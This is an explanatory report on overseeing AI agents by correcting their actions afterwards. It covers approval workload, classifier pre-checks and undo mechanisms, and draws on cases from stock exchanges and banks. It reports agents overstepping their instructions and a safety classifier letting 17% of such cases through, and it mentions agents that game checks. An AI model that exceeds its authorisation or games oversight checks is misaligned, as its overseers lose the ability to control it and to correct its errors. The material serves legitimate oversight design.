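# Correcting AI actions after the fact instead of approving them in advance

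## Approving actions in advance and correcting them afterwards

An AI agent is an AI model that acts through tools such as files, databases, email or payments. The usual way to control one is pre-approval, in which a person decides whether to allow an action before it takes effect. Stock exchanges, banks and software firms often let actions take effect first, then find and repair the errors. Several researchers have proposed the same approach for AI agents.

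The first argument for correcting actions afterwards is the amount of labor needed to approve each one in advance. If an agent takes 1,000 actions an hour and each takes a minute to review, every hour of its work creates 16.7 hours of review, so about 17 people must review without a break for as long as it runs. If it runs day and night, it needs 2,800 hours of review a week, or 70 people working 40 hours each. With a single reviewer, the agent can take only 60 actions an hour and spends 94% of its time waiting.

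Real systems already exceed that rate. Lin's *Towards self-driving codebases* describes an experiment at Cursor, a company that makes AI coding tools, in which hundreds of agents working at once on a web browser made about 10 million tool calls in a week. A tool call is one use of a tool, such as reading a file or running a command. The average was nearly 60,000 calls an hour, enough to occupy about 1,000 reviewers. Presumably many of those calls only read files, and nobody would want to review them all. But even the commits, which are saved batches of changes, reached about 1,000 an hour at the peak.

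In *Rewriting Bun in Rust*, Sumner (2026) describes moving Bun, a widely used program for running JavaScript, from the programming language Zig to Rust in 11 days. One engineer supervised up to 64 copies of Anthropic's model Claude at a time as they rewrote roughly 535,000 lines of code. Sumner estimates that the job would have taken three engineers about a year by hand. The finished change added just over a million lines. Reading them at one line a second without sleep would take a person 280 hours, longer than the 264 hours the whole project lasted.

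Sumner read a lot of the new code alongside the old but relied on machines for most of the checking. Other copies of Claude, instructed to find faults, reviewed each piece of work, and the code had to pass Bun's existing tests, which make over a million individual checks, before Sumner merged it into the main version. The rewrite still broke at least 19 things that had worked before, and the team fixed them afterwards. Anthropic owns Bun, so Sumner is not a neutral source. Bun also had more thorough tests than many projects do.

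Hiring the 17 reviewers might not solve the problem either, because the one-minute figure depends on their staying attentive. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes an experiment with 1,053 paid testers of the company's coding agent, Claude Code. Partway through each session, the experimenters replaced one permission request with a plainly dangerous command, and 13.6% of the testers refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. The testers had less to lose than real users because they were not working on their own projects. Anthropic was also promoting the automatic alternative that it compared with them.

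Evidence from ordinary work supports the same conclusion, though. *Habituation at the Gate* (2026) covers 11,429 reviews of AI-written code by 400 people who reviewed such code repeatedly. As they gained experience, their approval rate rose by 14.5 percentage points and their line-by-line comments fell by 22%. Approval of code written by people fell in the same projects over the same period.

### Pre-approval, automatic pre-checks and correction

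There are three ways to control an AI agent's actions. A person can decide on each action beforehand, a machine can decide beforehand, or someone can correct errors later. When a machine decides, it applies a rule before the action takes effect, which is called an automatic pre-check. Examples include a price limit on a stock order and a spending cap on a company card. Nobody judges the individual purchase, but the card blocks any purchase over the cap. After-the-fact correction means letting an action take effect, then finding and repairing errors.

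A pre-check keeps up with an agent at any speed, but it catches only what its rule describes. *Look Before You Leap* (2026) argues for pre-checks because wrongly refusing a valid action does less harm than missing a bad edit. The agent sees the refusal and can try again, whereas later tests may never touch the part that a bad edit damaged, and a person "cannot audit every action of a fast agent". This argument assumes that the agent makes honest mistakes. An agent that games the check needs stronger containment.

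One product can use all three. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes how the company's coding agent does this. Edits to files inside the user's project go ahead at once, because the user can review them later through version control, software that records changes to files. Shell commands, web requests and changes outside the project go first to a classifier, a separate model that judges whether the action is dangerous or goes beyond what the user authorised. If the classifier blocks three actions in a row, or 20 in a session, the agent stops and asks a person how to proceed.

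The classifier is a much looser pre-check than a price limit. Anthropic tested it on 52 real cases in which an agent had overstepped its instructions, and it let 17% through. It also wrongly blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier had identified the danger but wrongly classified the user as having consented to it.

Correcting errors afterwards can also be a deliberate choice to work faster. In the Cursor experiment, Lin at first required every commit to be fully correct. A single typo could then halt the whole system while many agents tried to fix it. Lin later allowed small errors and left other agents to fix them. Lin reports that the error rate stayed low and steady, but gives no figures. The browser was a research project not meant for outside use, so errors in it did little harm.

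In *When Agents Act Unwatched*, Shi and DiFranzo (2026) argue that dropping pre-approval moves the work of checking into the surrounding software, namely the permissions that limit an agent, the records of what it did, and the means of stopping and repairing it. They reviewed 63 public papers and documents about agents to see which of these each one made clear. The agent's access to tools was clear in 40 of them, and recovery from a wrong action in two. The count covers only what developers and researchers publish, so some systems may have recovery features that nobody has described.

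### Restoration, compensation and time

Correction comes in two forms, restoration and compensation. Restoration returns things to their earlier state, as when someone drags the wrong folder into the computer's recycle bin, notices, and drags it back. Compensation makes up for an action with another action, without undoing the first. If a waiter spills wine on a guest's coat and the restaurant pays for the cleaning, the guest ends up roughly as well off as before, but still has to go home without the coat.

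An undo button does not guarantee restoration. *Can You Undo It?* (Waghmare and Sufi, 2026) counts an action as restorable only if there is a full record of the earlier state, whoever is acting already has the power to put that state back without another person's help, and no outside party has seen, received or acted on the changed state. Deleting a public post can meet the first two conditions and fail the last, because its readers may remember it. Even an action that someone can later compensate for may do serious harm in the meantime. For these reasons, Waghmare and Sufi do not consider an available undo enough, on its own, to let an agent act alone.

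*Exercised, Rarely Recovered* (Hapuarachchi, 2026) examined 38 coding agents and similar systems in practical use. Most documented some way to restore the agent's own files or session, but none offered a way to compensate for effects the agent had already caused in outside systems, such as a message sent or an order placed.

An action is irreversible if nobody can undo its important consequences or adequately compensate for them. Whether an action is irreversible often depends on how much time has passed. The correction window is the time after an action during which people can still undo its consequences or compensate for them. Detection delay is the time between an erroneous action and someone noticing it. Finality is the point after which nobody has the right to reverse a trade or payment.

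Suppose an agent pays the same invoice twice on a Monday, and the bank will reverse such a payment on request until Wednesday night. If the bookkeeper notices on Tuesday, the detection delay is one day and the bank will reverse the second payment. By Thursday, the payment is final. The company can still ask the supplier to return the money, and an honest supplier will, so finality does not always close the correction window. But the outcome then depends on the supplier's goodwill or on a lawsuit.

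A correction works only if the error is both detected and repaired within the window. An agent's speed makes this harder in a way that the reviewer arithmetic does not include. If someone notices an error after eight hours, an agent that takes 1,000 actions an hour will have taken 8,000 more, and some of them may build on the mistake.

### The GoEx proposal

*GoEx* (Patil, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) seems to be the first full statement of after-the-fact correction for agents that run on language models. Patil, Zhang and colleagues contrast approving an action in advance, which they call "pre-facto validation", with "post-facto validation", in which a person looks at what the action produced and then decides whether to keep it. Their central claim is that a result is often easier to judge than a proposal. The proposals are usually code, and people are bad at predicting what unfamiliar code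 will do.

Under the proposal, acting first is tolerable only if the action can be undone or, when it can't, if the harm the agent could do is limited. The proposal calls this limit "damage confinement". For example, a user who accepts the risk of a pizza going to the wrong address would not let the agent near a bank account. Damage confinement restricts what the agent can access before it acts, so in practice it is an automatic check made in advance, and the proposal never relied on correction alone.

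They also built a prototype, GoEx. When a user asks the agent to act through an outside service such as the messaging program Slack, GoEx looks in a table for an action that would reverse the requested one. If the table has no entry, the language model writes a reversing action, and the software records whether it worked. The model can thus be wrong about any given reversal "at most once". Developers who need a guarantee can fill in the table themselves and restrict the agent to the actions in it. To limit damage, GoEx releases only the passwords and keys that match the user's request, so a request to send a Slack message does not release the user's bank password.

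GoEx offers two ways to undo a database change. The model can write a command that reverses it, which the software first tests on a small mock-up of the database, or the database can leave the change uncommitted until the user confirms or cancels it. Leaving the change uncommitted guarantees that it can be undone cleanly, but slows the system down. A reversing command lets other users keep working, but it works only if the model wrote it correctly. GoEx handles files in much the same way, with version control as the dependable option.

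Patil and colleagues acknowledge that correcting actions afterwards has limits. Nobody can recall an email once some time has passed, so the user must rely on damage confinement, for instance by letting the agent read mail but not send it. They also call their preference for judging results partly philosophical. They write that it is better to taste a cake than to check its recipe, but that for an audit report it may be better to check the process. A bad audit report is harder to spot than a bad cake, because it can read well even if nobody carried out the checks behind it.

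Patil and colleagues argued for GoEx's design and built a prototype, but they did not measure how many errors people catch when they review results instead of proposals, or how much harm the undo prevents. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) gives indirect evidence from a survey of 203 developers who use coding agents. Of those who carefully reviewed most or all of the code their agents produced, 61% still often approved at least one type of agent action without a close look. This suggests that many developers already review the result more carefully than some of the actions that lead to it. The survey cannot show whether reviewing the code catches the mistakes that matter, and such a review would miss a command that leaks a password, because the leak leaves no trace in the finished code.

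### The argument from precedent

Other researchers have since supported the idea by pointing to existing systems that work this way. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (2025) cites the GoEx prototype and proposes shared systems for voiding or undoing what agents do, much as banks void fraudulent transactions and social media companies take down content. *Parallax* (2026) proposes that agents save the earlier state before any destructive action, just as databases keep logs that let them cancel a half-finished change. It keeps human approval for actions on outside systems, such as sending emails and publishing messages.

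The argument from these precedents is that a firm could let an AI agent act without pre-approval if it can cancel, reverse or roll back what the agent does. Exchanges, banks and software firms handle far more actions than people could approve one at a time. They accept some errors because an exchange can cancel certain erroneous trades, a bank can reverse some payments and a software firm can return a program to an earlier version. An AI agent also takes too many actions for its reviewers to approve each one.

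This argument by analogy depends on two conditions. The institutions must owe their safety mainly to correction, rather than to the automatic checks and legal powers that surround it, and an agent's mistakes must resemble those that the institutions can repair. An exchange has authority over both sides of a trade, but an agent may, within a minute, edit a file that its owner controls and send a message to a stranger over whom its owner has no control.

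If an agent's actions could always be reversed, developers might build weaker safeguards and users might watch their agents less closely, and whoever runs the reversal system would bear the cost. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* raises this objection to its own proposal and suggests that, as with insurance, users who want access to reversal could pay a premium or part of each loss.

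## How stock exchanges cancel erroneous trades

Stock exchanges can cancel completed trades, and US markets have had written rules for this since at least 1990. But since 2022, the exchanges have canceled trades much less often during the trading day, because automatic price limits now prevent most erroneous trades.

### The rule for cancelling a trade

In the US, the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA) writes and enforces rules for brokers under the supervision of the government's market regulator, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). FINRA's *11892. Clearly Erroneous Transactions in Exchange-Listed Securities* covers trades that brokers make in listed shares away from the exchanges, and the exchanges apply very similar rules to trades on their own systems. When FINRA or an exchange declares a trade null and void, neither side owes the other anything, so cancellation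 is a form of restoration.

Under the FINRA rule, a senior FINRA officer normally starts the review of a trade. A broker can request a review only if a fault in its own systems caused a trade outside the price limits then in force, and it must certify that the fault was genuine. On an exchange, trading firms can also file claims.

An exchange officer compares the price of the trade with a reference price, normally the last sale anywhere in the US market before that trade. If the gap reaches a set percentage, the trade is "clearly erroneous". The percentage depends on the share's price, the number of securities involved and whether the trade took place during normal trading hours (9:30 a.m. to 4 p.m. Eastern Time).

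| Reference price or event | Threshold in normal hours | Threshold outside normal hours |
|---|---|---|
| Up to $25 | 10% | 20% |
| Over $25 and up to $50 | 5% | 10% |
| Over $50 | 3% | 6% |
| 5 to 19 securities within five minutes | 10% | 10% |
| 20 or more securities within five minutes | 30% | 30% |

The normal-hours column now applies only to the few securities that have no automatic price limits, such as warrants.

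Suppose a share last sold for $40, and someone trades it at 7 p.m. The threshold at that hour is 10% from the last sale price, so the officer would normally cancel a trade at $36 or less, or at $44 or more. A trade at $37 would stand, even if the seller typed the wrong price. The officer has some leeway when fewer than five securities are involved, and may also consider such things as company news, a system malfunction or a recent trading halt.

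Because the reference price moves with each sale, a fall in small steps may never reach the threshold. A share that trades at $40, $37, $34 and then $31 has lost 22.5% of its value, but each price is within 10% of the one before. FINRA can choose a different reference price when markets are extremely volatile, but the officer then has to judge which was the last sound price.

The officer must generally act within 30 minutes of learning of the trade. In extraordinary circumstances, the officer has until trading starts the next day. FINRA then notifies both sides, and either can appeal unless FINRA made the ruling jointly with one or more exchanges. Under FINRA's *11891. General*, a broker that refuses to carry out a final ruling commits misconduct, so FINRA can cancel a trade even if one side objects.

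The rule gives FINRA more time when brokers trade a security for several days based on the same serious misunderstanding of its terms. FINRA can then cancel the whole series, except for trades that have reached their settlement date, when the shares and the money are due to change hands.

Under FINRA Rule 11891, a broker's claim that it entered an order by mistake or wasn't paying attention may not be enough to get a trade canceled. If a claim of error were enough, any trader could back out of a trade whenever the price moved the wrong way, and the honest party on the other side would bear the loss.

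Many of the mistakes an AI agent could make would stand under FINRA's rules. Suppose its owner wants 1,000 shares, and the agent buys 10,000 at the market price. Rule 11891's definition of a clear error includes an obvious mistake in the number of shares, but the thresholds in Rule 11892 measure only price, and the price was normal. FINRA also doesn't use this power to cancel trades by someone who has broken into a customer's account, because it treats those as fraud. An owner whose agent was taken over by a hacker would probably need some other remedy.

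### The crash of May 2010

In the flash crash of May 6, 2010, the prices of many US shares collapsed and recovered within minutes. FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators* reports that more than 20,000 trades in over 300 securities took place at prices more than 60% away from the 2:40 p.m. prices. The exchanges and FINRA agreed to cancel these trades after the market closed, but they let many more trades stand at badly depressed prices.

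This treated people who had nearly the same accident very differently. Someone who sold a $50 share for $19 got the share back, but someone who sold one for $21 lost $29 because that price was only 58% below the earlier one.

Cancellation could also hurt firms that had done nothing wrong. Suppose a firm bought 1,000 of those shares at $19 and sold them a few minutes later at $30, for a profit of $11,000. The purchase was 62% below the earlier price and the sale only 40% below it, so the exchanges would cancel the purchase and let the sale stand. The firm would then have sold 1,000 shares it did not own. Buying them at $50 would cost it $20,000 more than it had received for them.

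Staff of the SEC and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission interviewed trading firms afterwards. Some firms' automated systems had shut down during the crash, and traders had to decide what to do next. They considered whether the prices were real or the result of bad data, how much risk they had already taken on and, according to FOW, whether the exchanges might cancel their trades. In their final report, the staff concluded that doubt about which trades will be cancelled can make firms less willing to trade.

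Doubt about whether trades will be canceled matters most in a crash, when prices recover only if someone is willing to buy. The power to cancel trades is meant to repair the damage from a crash, but it can discourage buyers who would otherwise limit that damage. It is unclear from the interviews how much of the fall came from this doubt, since the same firms had several other reasons to stop trading.

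The SEC approved changes to the cancellation rules that September. According to FINRA (2022), the changes made treatment uniform for events involving 20 or more securities and gave officials less discretion to depart from the published thresholds. The threshold for events of that size is now 30%, which traders know in advance. FINRA also coordinates with the exchanges and generally lets a trade stand if any exchange has let a similar one stand. This reduces the risk that a firm's purchase is canceled in one market while its sale in another stands.

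Businesses that deal with AI agents could face the same doubt. If a customer's agent can cancel orders and nobody knows on what grounds, a supplier has a reason to delay shipping until the right to cancel expires.

### Knight Capital

Knight Capital was one of the largest share-dealing firms in the US. On August 1, 2012, it started using new trading software, but a technician had not copied the new code to one of its eight servers. Old code on that server kept sending orders after it had bought or sold enough. In about 45 minutes, while handling only 212 customer orders, Knight made more than 4 million trades in 154 stocks.

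The exchanges cancelled trades in only six of those stocks, where prices had moved by at least 30%. The other trades stood, and Knight lost more than $460 million. It survived only because outside investors put in new money within days.

Although nobody doubted that the trades were a mistake, the firms on the other side had bought and sold in good faith, at prices that did not reach the threshold for cancellation. Cancelling millions of trades would have moved much of Knight's loss onto them. Leaving the loss with Knight also gave every other firm a reason to check its own software. The SEC later fined Knight $12 million for inadequate automatic controls on its outgoing orders.

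The Knight case is a warning for anyone who plans to run a fast agent and reverse its mistakes later. The exchanges had the legal power to cancel trades and learned of the problem the same morning, but almost all of the damage to Knight was permanent because each trade, taken alone, looked ordinary enough to stand.

### From cancellation to price bands

After the 2010 crash, the exchanges and FINRA also designed an automatic pre-check called Limit Up-Limit Down, which the SEC approved in 2012 and which came into use in 2013. The SEC's *In the Matter of New York Stock Exchange LLC* (2026) explains that a computer averages a share's price over the previous five minutes and sets price bands the same fixed percentage above and below that average. The exchanges must prevent trades outside the bands. If the best quotes remain at a band for 15 seconds, trading in that share pauses.

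FINRA gives the example of a share that trades at $20, with bands at $18 and $22. A large order to buy pushes the price up to $22, and trading pauses for five minutes. During the pause, the sender withdraws the order. If the order was a mistake, the pause gave the sender time to notice it before it did more harm, and nobody had to cancel a trade. If the higher price reflects real news, buyers and sellers can resume trading at a new price after the pause.

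For several years the two systems overlapped, so FINRA or an exchange could cancel a trade even if its price was within the bands. Some firms objected as early as 2012 because they wanted to be sure that trades within the bands would stand. In 2022 the exchanges and FINRA changed their rules to give firms that certainty. FINRA argued that the bands could be considered better protection than cancellation because they prevent erroneous trades from happening. *Clearly Erroneous Execution Rules* (2026), a notice from the new Texas Stock Exchange (TXSE), confirms that trades within the bands still stand, with a few exceptions.

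An exchange can still cancel a trade if the security has no price bands, if the bands were unavailable at the time, or if a technical fault let the trade through outside them. It can also cancel trades made after the share's home exchange ordered a halt.

The bands can also be wrong because the computer calculated them from a bad price. FINRA gives the example of a company whose shares closed at $5 before the company merged every ten of them into one. Each new share should be worth about $50. If the new shares still open at $5, the computer sets the bands at $4.50 and $5.50, and trades at about a tenth of the right price pass the check. FINRA can then use $50 as the reference price and cancel the trades.

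Exchanges had a working way to cancel erroneous trades and clear authority over both parties, but they still moved most error handling to an automatic pre-trade check once they had a good one. They kept cancellation for cases in which that check fails. Their experience does not support the idea that a fast system can do without advance checks.

But a share price is unusually easy for a machine to check, because it is a single number and a reliable estimate of the right value is available every second. Many things an AI agent does, such as replying to a customer or reorganising a folder, have no equivalent number. For those actions, the choice may be between correcting mistakes afterwards and using a much less reliable check beforehand.

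### Trading at night

Limit Up-Limit Down operates only in normal hours, so the exchanges had to choose new protections for overnight trading. In April 2026, the SEC approved a Nasdaq session from 9 p.m. to 4 a.m., according to its *Self-Regulatory Organizations; The Nasdaq Stock Market LLC; Notice of Filing* (2026). Nasdaq planned to rely on its cancellation rules throughout the night and to have a dedicated team on duty to process claims.

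Nasdaq also included a pre-check, which rejects most orders priced beyond other traders' best quote by more than 10% or 50 cents, whichever is greater. The check does not work when there is no quote to compare with. If the only quote is a mistake, an order that accepts it will pass.

In late May, the exchanges jointly asked to add price bands at night too. Nasdaq's *Twenty-Seventh Amendment of the Plan to Address Extraordinary Market Volatility* (2026) argues that a single order is more likely to move the price a long way at night because fewer people are trading. Private trading venues that already operated overnight had voluntarily adopted limits of 20%. The SEC's *Joint Industry Plan; Order Granting Approval of the Twenty-Seventh Amendment* (2026) approved the same percentage in August. The exchanges scheduled both the bands and the first night session for December 6, 2026.

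The night bands stay fixed and are based on two prices, the official close and the last sale of a standard-sized lot by 7:45 p.m. The lower band is 20% below the lower price, and the upper band is 20% above the higher one. If a share closes at $40 and its last such sale is at $44, it can trade between $32 and $52.80 that night.

These bands are wide enough that some trades inside them can still be cancelled. Suppose the last sale was at $40, and at 2 a.m. someone sells at $35. The price is above the lower band, so the trade goes through, but it is 12.5% away from the last sale, which is enough to cancel it under FINRA's thresholds. A trade inside the bands at noon would normally stand, but at night the bands stop only the most extreme errors, and people deal with many of the rest afterwards.

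Price bands also block some trades that are not mistakes. When bad news breaks at midnight, a share may really be worth 40% less. Clancy (2026), in *Limit band risks stale prices in 24/7 markets, SEC warned*, reports that roundtable participants told the SEC that such limits could leave stocks trading at unrealistic values. The exchanges accept that the bands may slow price movements somewhat. If the bands get in the way, a company's main listing exchange can halt trading in its shares until the night session ends.

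Using trades on Blue Ocean, a private overnight venue, Nasdaq estimated that the bands would have affected about one security a night on average, and less than 0.1% of volume. But Blue Ocean already rejected orders more than 20% away from its own reference price, so the data did not include the orders that the new bands would block. Nasdaq therefore counted trades at least 18% away as a stand-in. The exchanges plan to replace the fixed bands with moving ones in 2027, once they have better data.

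Overnight trading still made up only 0.8% of all US share trading in the second quarter of 2026, according to an analysis cited in ABC News' *US stock markets to launch overnight trading late Sunday* (2026).

A very small trade in a quiet market can cause large losses elsewhere. *1股SK海力士触发6000万美元爆仓后，韩国Nextrade紧急叫停盘前极限价格下单* (2026), a report on the Chinese financial news site 金融界, describes an example from South Korea. On July 28, 2026, before the main market opened, one share of the chipmaker SK Hynix sold on the trading venue Nextrade for about 29% less than its previous close. Hyperliquid, a cryptocurrency exchange outside the country, used that price to value contracts that track the share. Many of its customers had borrowed money to bet that the share would rise. Within two minutes, Hyperliquid's system had closed about $60 million of their positions across roughly 960 accounts.

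Cancelling the sale of one share would not have reopened those positions, because Nextrade has no authority over Hyperliquid. The firm that designed the contracts promised to compensate the customers in full, but called this a one-time measure. South Korea's existing 30% price limit was too wide to stop the trade. Nextrade responded with a tighter pre-check and a temporary ban on pre-market orders at the extreme end of the permitted range.

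### The failed opening of January 2023

The New York Stock Exchange (NYSE) had price bands in place on January 24, 2023, when it had to cancel thousands of trades. It normally opens trading in each share with an auction, which collects orders and finds a single price that suits as many of them as possible. That price is the starting point for the bands. That morning, the exchange failed to hold the auction for 2,824 of its 3,421 listed securities.

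The SEC traced the failure to the previous evening, when NYSE staff switched on a backup trading system for maintenance. When they finished, they sent the shutdown command to the main system, which was already off, so the backup kept running. An automatic check at about 11 p.m. detected a problem, but staff blamed it on unfinished maintenance and marked the check as passed.

During the night, the backup sent blank price quotes for the 2,824 securities to the market data feed. Staff discovered that both systems were running, shut down the backup and restarted the main one. The restart erased the main system's record that these securities already had quotes that day. But the blank quotes were still in the data feed, so the main system received them again when it reconnected, and treated them as evidence that the auctions had already taken place. By 3:33 a.m., staff believed they had fixed everything.

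Trading opened at 9:30 without the auctions. The first trade in each affected share set the starting point for that share's price bands, and some of those first trades were far from the prices elsewhere in the market. Trading paused almost at once in 84 securities. Staff investigated the pauses and confirmed that the bands had triggered them correctly, but did not ask why the bands were in the wrong place. The exchange announced at 9:48 that all its systems were working.

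Staff realised at about 10:09, 39 minutes after the opening, that some auctions had not taken place. At 10:53 they knew that the problem went beyond the 84 paused securities but were still trying to count the others. The exchange had been monitoring whether each security was open for trading, but it had no procedure for checking whether an auction had opened it.

According to the exchange's statement in Markets Media's *Resolution of NYSE Opening Auctions Technical Issue* (2023), NYSE cancelled trades that took place after 9:30 but before it received the price bands, and at prices further from the reference price than the bands would normally allow. About 4,341 trades in 251 securities met both conditions. NYSE cancelled most of them the same day and planned to cancel the rest the next day.

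This left trades standing in more than 2,500 of the affected securities. Many of these trades were probably at reasonable prices. Others may have taken place inside bands that the computer had calculated from a bad first trade. Besides canceling trades, NYSE paid more than $5.77 million to compensate member firms that claimed losses from the event. In March 2026 it agreed to pay a $9 million penalty to the SEC, without admitting or denying the findings.

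NYSE's repairs afterwards combined all three kinds of control. It now checks automatically that each auction has taken place, and the main system ignores data-feed information about its own securities from before 9:30. Staff also need a second person's approval before they can mark a failed system check as passed. This pre-approval adds little work because the decision is rare, but a mistake in it can affect the whole market.

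The SEC's account also shows that detection can be slow even at an institution that watches its systems closely. The exchange had alarms, and an SEC representative called at 9:50 to ask about the pauses, but staff still spent most of the first 40 minutes investigating the wrong cause.

### Cancelling trades without the right to do so

US exchanges can cancel trades because their members accept rules that allow this before they trade. Quoine, which ran a cryptocurrency exchange in Singapore, cancelled trades that its own terms described as irreversible.

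In April 2017, a fault cut off Quoine's trading software from outside prices, and most orders disappeared from its market. B2C2, a firm that traded there, used an algorithm whose programmer had set very high fallback prices in case it lacked market data. Quoine's system then began closing some customers' positions automatically, and the only orders left to match them with were B2C2's. The customers' accounts paid about 10 bitcoins for each unit of ether, another cryptocurrency, roughly 250 times the going rate. Quoine noticed the next day and reversed the trades without B2C2's consent.

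B2C2 sued, and in 2020 Singapore's Court of Appeal ruled that Quoine had broken their contract. Quoine pointed to a risk statement on its website that reserved the right to cancel trades at abnormal prices, but the court decided that this statement had never become part of the contract.

Quoine also argued that the trades were void because they rested on an obvious mistake. Under Singapore law, that defense depends on what the other party knew, but two computer programs had made these contracts. The majority therefore looked at what B2C2's programmer had known and intended, and found that the programmer had not set the fallback prices to exploit others' errors. One judge disagreed and would have allowed the reversal, reasoning that any reasonable trader who saw the prices would have known at once that something had gone badly wrong.

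Quoine was technically able to reverse the trades and had a strong case that the prices were absurd, but it still lost. A company that wants to be able to reverse its AI agent's deals would be safer if the other side agreed to allow reversals before the agent made any deals.

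## How banks reverse payments, and when they cannot

A bank can reverse a payment only as far as the payment system's rules allow, and those rules differ widely. Card issuers routinely take money back from merchants even when the merchants object. After an instant transfer or a cryptocurrency payment, the sender can usually recover the money only if someone else is willing to return it.

### One mistaken payment in five systems

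Suppose a homeowner in the US asks an AI agent to pay a $5,000 deposit to a builder. The agent pays a different builder with a nearly identical name, and the homeowner notices two days later.

The agent could have paid by credit card, wire transfer, the Automated Clearing House (ACH), FedNow or stablecoin. ACH is the network US banks use to exchange salaries and bill payments in batches. FedNow is an instant-payment service that the Federal Reserve, the US central bank, started in 2023. A stablecoin is a cryptocurrency whose issuer tries to keep its value fixed, usually at one dollar.

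| System | Who can bring the money back | Accepted reasons | Time limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Credit card | The bank that issued the card | Fraud, wrong amount, goods or services not delivered or not accepted | 60 days from the first statement under federal law; generally 120 days under Visa's rules |
| ACH | The sender's bank, if the recipient's bank cooperates | Duplicate payment, wrong account, wrong amount, some wrong dates | Five banking days after settlement |
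| Wire transfer | The recipient's bank, if it agrees | Unauthorized or duplicate payment, wrong recipient, too large an amount | None, but the bank can refuse |
| FedNow | The recipient's bank, if it agrees | Whatever the sender's bank puts in its request | None, but the bank can refuse |
| Stablecoin | The recipient, or sometimes the issuer | Issuers usually act only on a court or police order | None |

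If the agent paid by credit card, the homeowner can dispute the payment with the bank that issued the card. In a process called a chargeback, that bank refunds the $5,000 and recovers it from the builder's bank, which takes it from the builder. The builder can contest the chargeback with evidence that it did the work, but here it has none. Chargeflow's *AI Agent Chargeback Liability* (2026), a guide from a firm that sells dispute software to merchants, says the builder's bank bears the loss if the builder cannot pay. The homeowner can therefore recover the money even if the builder refuses to cooperate or goes bankrupt.

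If the agent paid by ACH, the homeowner's bank can send a reversal, which is a second payment in the opposite direction. Nacha's *Reversals* (2021), a briefing from the organization that writes the ACH rules, lists payment to the wrong account as a permitted reason, and two days is well within Nacha's time limit. But the builder's bank does not have to process the reversal, according to Nacha's *RMAG Originator Essentials* (2024), and may send it back if the builder's account is short of money.

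The permitted reasons also cover only errors in the payment itself. If the agent had paid the right builder for the wrong kitchen, the homeowner's bank could not reverse the payment, though a credit card customer might still have grounds to dispute the charge.

After five banking days, the homeowner's bank can still ask the builder's bank to return the money. Under a rule in Nacha's *ACH Operations Bulletin #1-2024* (2024), the builder's bank must respond within ten banking days, but it can refuse. Before April 2025, it did not have to respond.

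A homeowner who pays by wire transfer has less protection. Every US state has adopted nearly the same law for wires, Article 4A of the Uniform Commercial Code. Under it, the builder's bank may credit the account number on the order without checking that the name matches. Once that bank has accepted the payment, the homeowner's bank can cancel it only if the builder's bank agrees. If the builder's bank refuses, the homeowner has to sue the builder under the general law on mistaken payments, which may cost more than $5,000.

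FedNow payments move too fast for a two-day delay. The builder's bank must make the money available as soon as it accepts the payment, a requirement the Federal Reserve proposed in the Federal Register (2021). The homeowner's bank can ask for a return, but by then the builder may have spent or moved the money.

If the agent paid in stablecoins, no bank handled the transfer and nobody has a duty to consider a complaint. The homeowner can ask the builder to send the money back, if the account belongs to the builder. If the agent mistyped the address, the money may have gone to a stranger or to an account that nobody can open.

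### Citibank and Revlon

Even a large bank can struggle to recover a wire transfer. Citibank administered a $1.8 billion loan to the cosmetics company Revlon, passing Revlon's payments on to the lenders. On August 11, 2020, it meant to send them $7.8 million in interest but sent more than $900 million of its own money, enough to repay everything they were owed (Consumer Financial Services Law Monitor, 2022).

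Citibank's software could make this interest payment only by processing a repayment of the whole loan, with the principal diverted to an internal account. To divert the principal, staff had to fill in three fields, but they filled in only one. The trial court found that all three people who approved the payment (the person who entered it, the person who checked it and the manager who gave final approval) believed that one field was enough.

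The manager saw an on-screen warning that money would leave the bank, but it did not give the amount, and the manager expected the interest to leave anyway. A fourth reviewer with the same belief about the software would probably have approved the payment too. An automatic check before payment that compared the outgoing total with the interest due would have shown that the total was more than 100 times too large.

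Citibank staff noticed the error the next day and asked for the money back. Some lenders returned about $385 million, according to the law firm Choate (2022), but a group of investment managers refused to return more than $500 million. Revlon was in financial trouble and its debt traded far below face value, so by returning the money, the managers would have exchanged full repayment for a loan that Revlon might never repay.

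In February 2021, a federal district court in New York ruled for the lenders. New York law normally requires people to return mistaken payments, but it has an exception, known as discharge for value, for a creditor who receives money it is owed. Loeb & Loeb (2022) list four findings behind the ruling. Revlon owed the lenders money on the day of the payment, the lenders received exactly what it owed them, they had not caused the mistake, and they had no notice of it.

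The exact match helped the lenders because it made the payments look like a deliberate repayment. The error was hard to reverse because each payment looked normal to the lender that received it. Most of Knight Capital's trades were hard to reverse for the same reason.

The Second Circuit overturned the decision in *Citibank v. Brigade* on September 8, 2022. The loan was not due for another three years, so the lenders had no right to the money yet. According to Seward & Kissel's *Down to the Wire*, the exception now applies only if the debt is already payable and the recipient has no reason to suspect a mistake. The lenders had reason to ask whether the payment was a mistake, because it repaid a struggling company's entire loan early and without the usual notice.

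Citibank detected its mistake after one day but still needed almost 25 months to establish its right to the rest of the money. Revlon filed for bankruptcy in June 2022, before the appeals court ruled, so if Citibank had lost, it could have been left with a claim against a bankrupt company. An ordinary customer who sent $5,000 by mistake could not afford such a lawsuit.

Citibank's chief executive, Jane Fraser, called the payment a "massive unforced error", according to American Banker's *Citigroup wins appeal in $500 million Revlon transfer case*, and pointed to manual processes that the bank needed to automate. Automation is a reasonable response to the mistaken payment, but it doesn't address the bank's inability to recover a finished wire without the recipients' consent or a court's help.

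### Faster payments, final sooner

When payments took days, banks had some time to stop them. Instant payments remove most of that time, which helps both honest customers and thieves. The UK has had instant bank transfers since 2008, and criminals learned to trick people into making transfers themselves. Because the victim had authorized the transfer, the bank usually had no legal duty to refund it.

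In October 2024, the UK's Payment Systems Regulator began requiring banks to reimburse most of these victims. The victim's bank must normally pay within five business days, up to £85,000 per claim, and the bank that received the money pays half. The victim's bank can deduct up to £100 and refuse a claim from someone who was grossly negligent.

This rule compensates the victim without recovering the money from the thief, who may keep all of it. The victim ends up nearly as well off as before, and the two banks share the loss, which gives them a reason to catch the next scam earlier. Splitting the cost matters because the receiving bank opened the thief's account.

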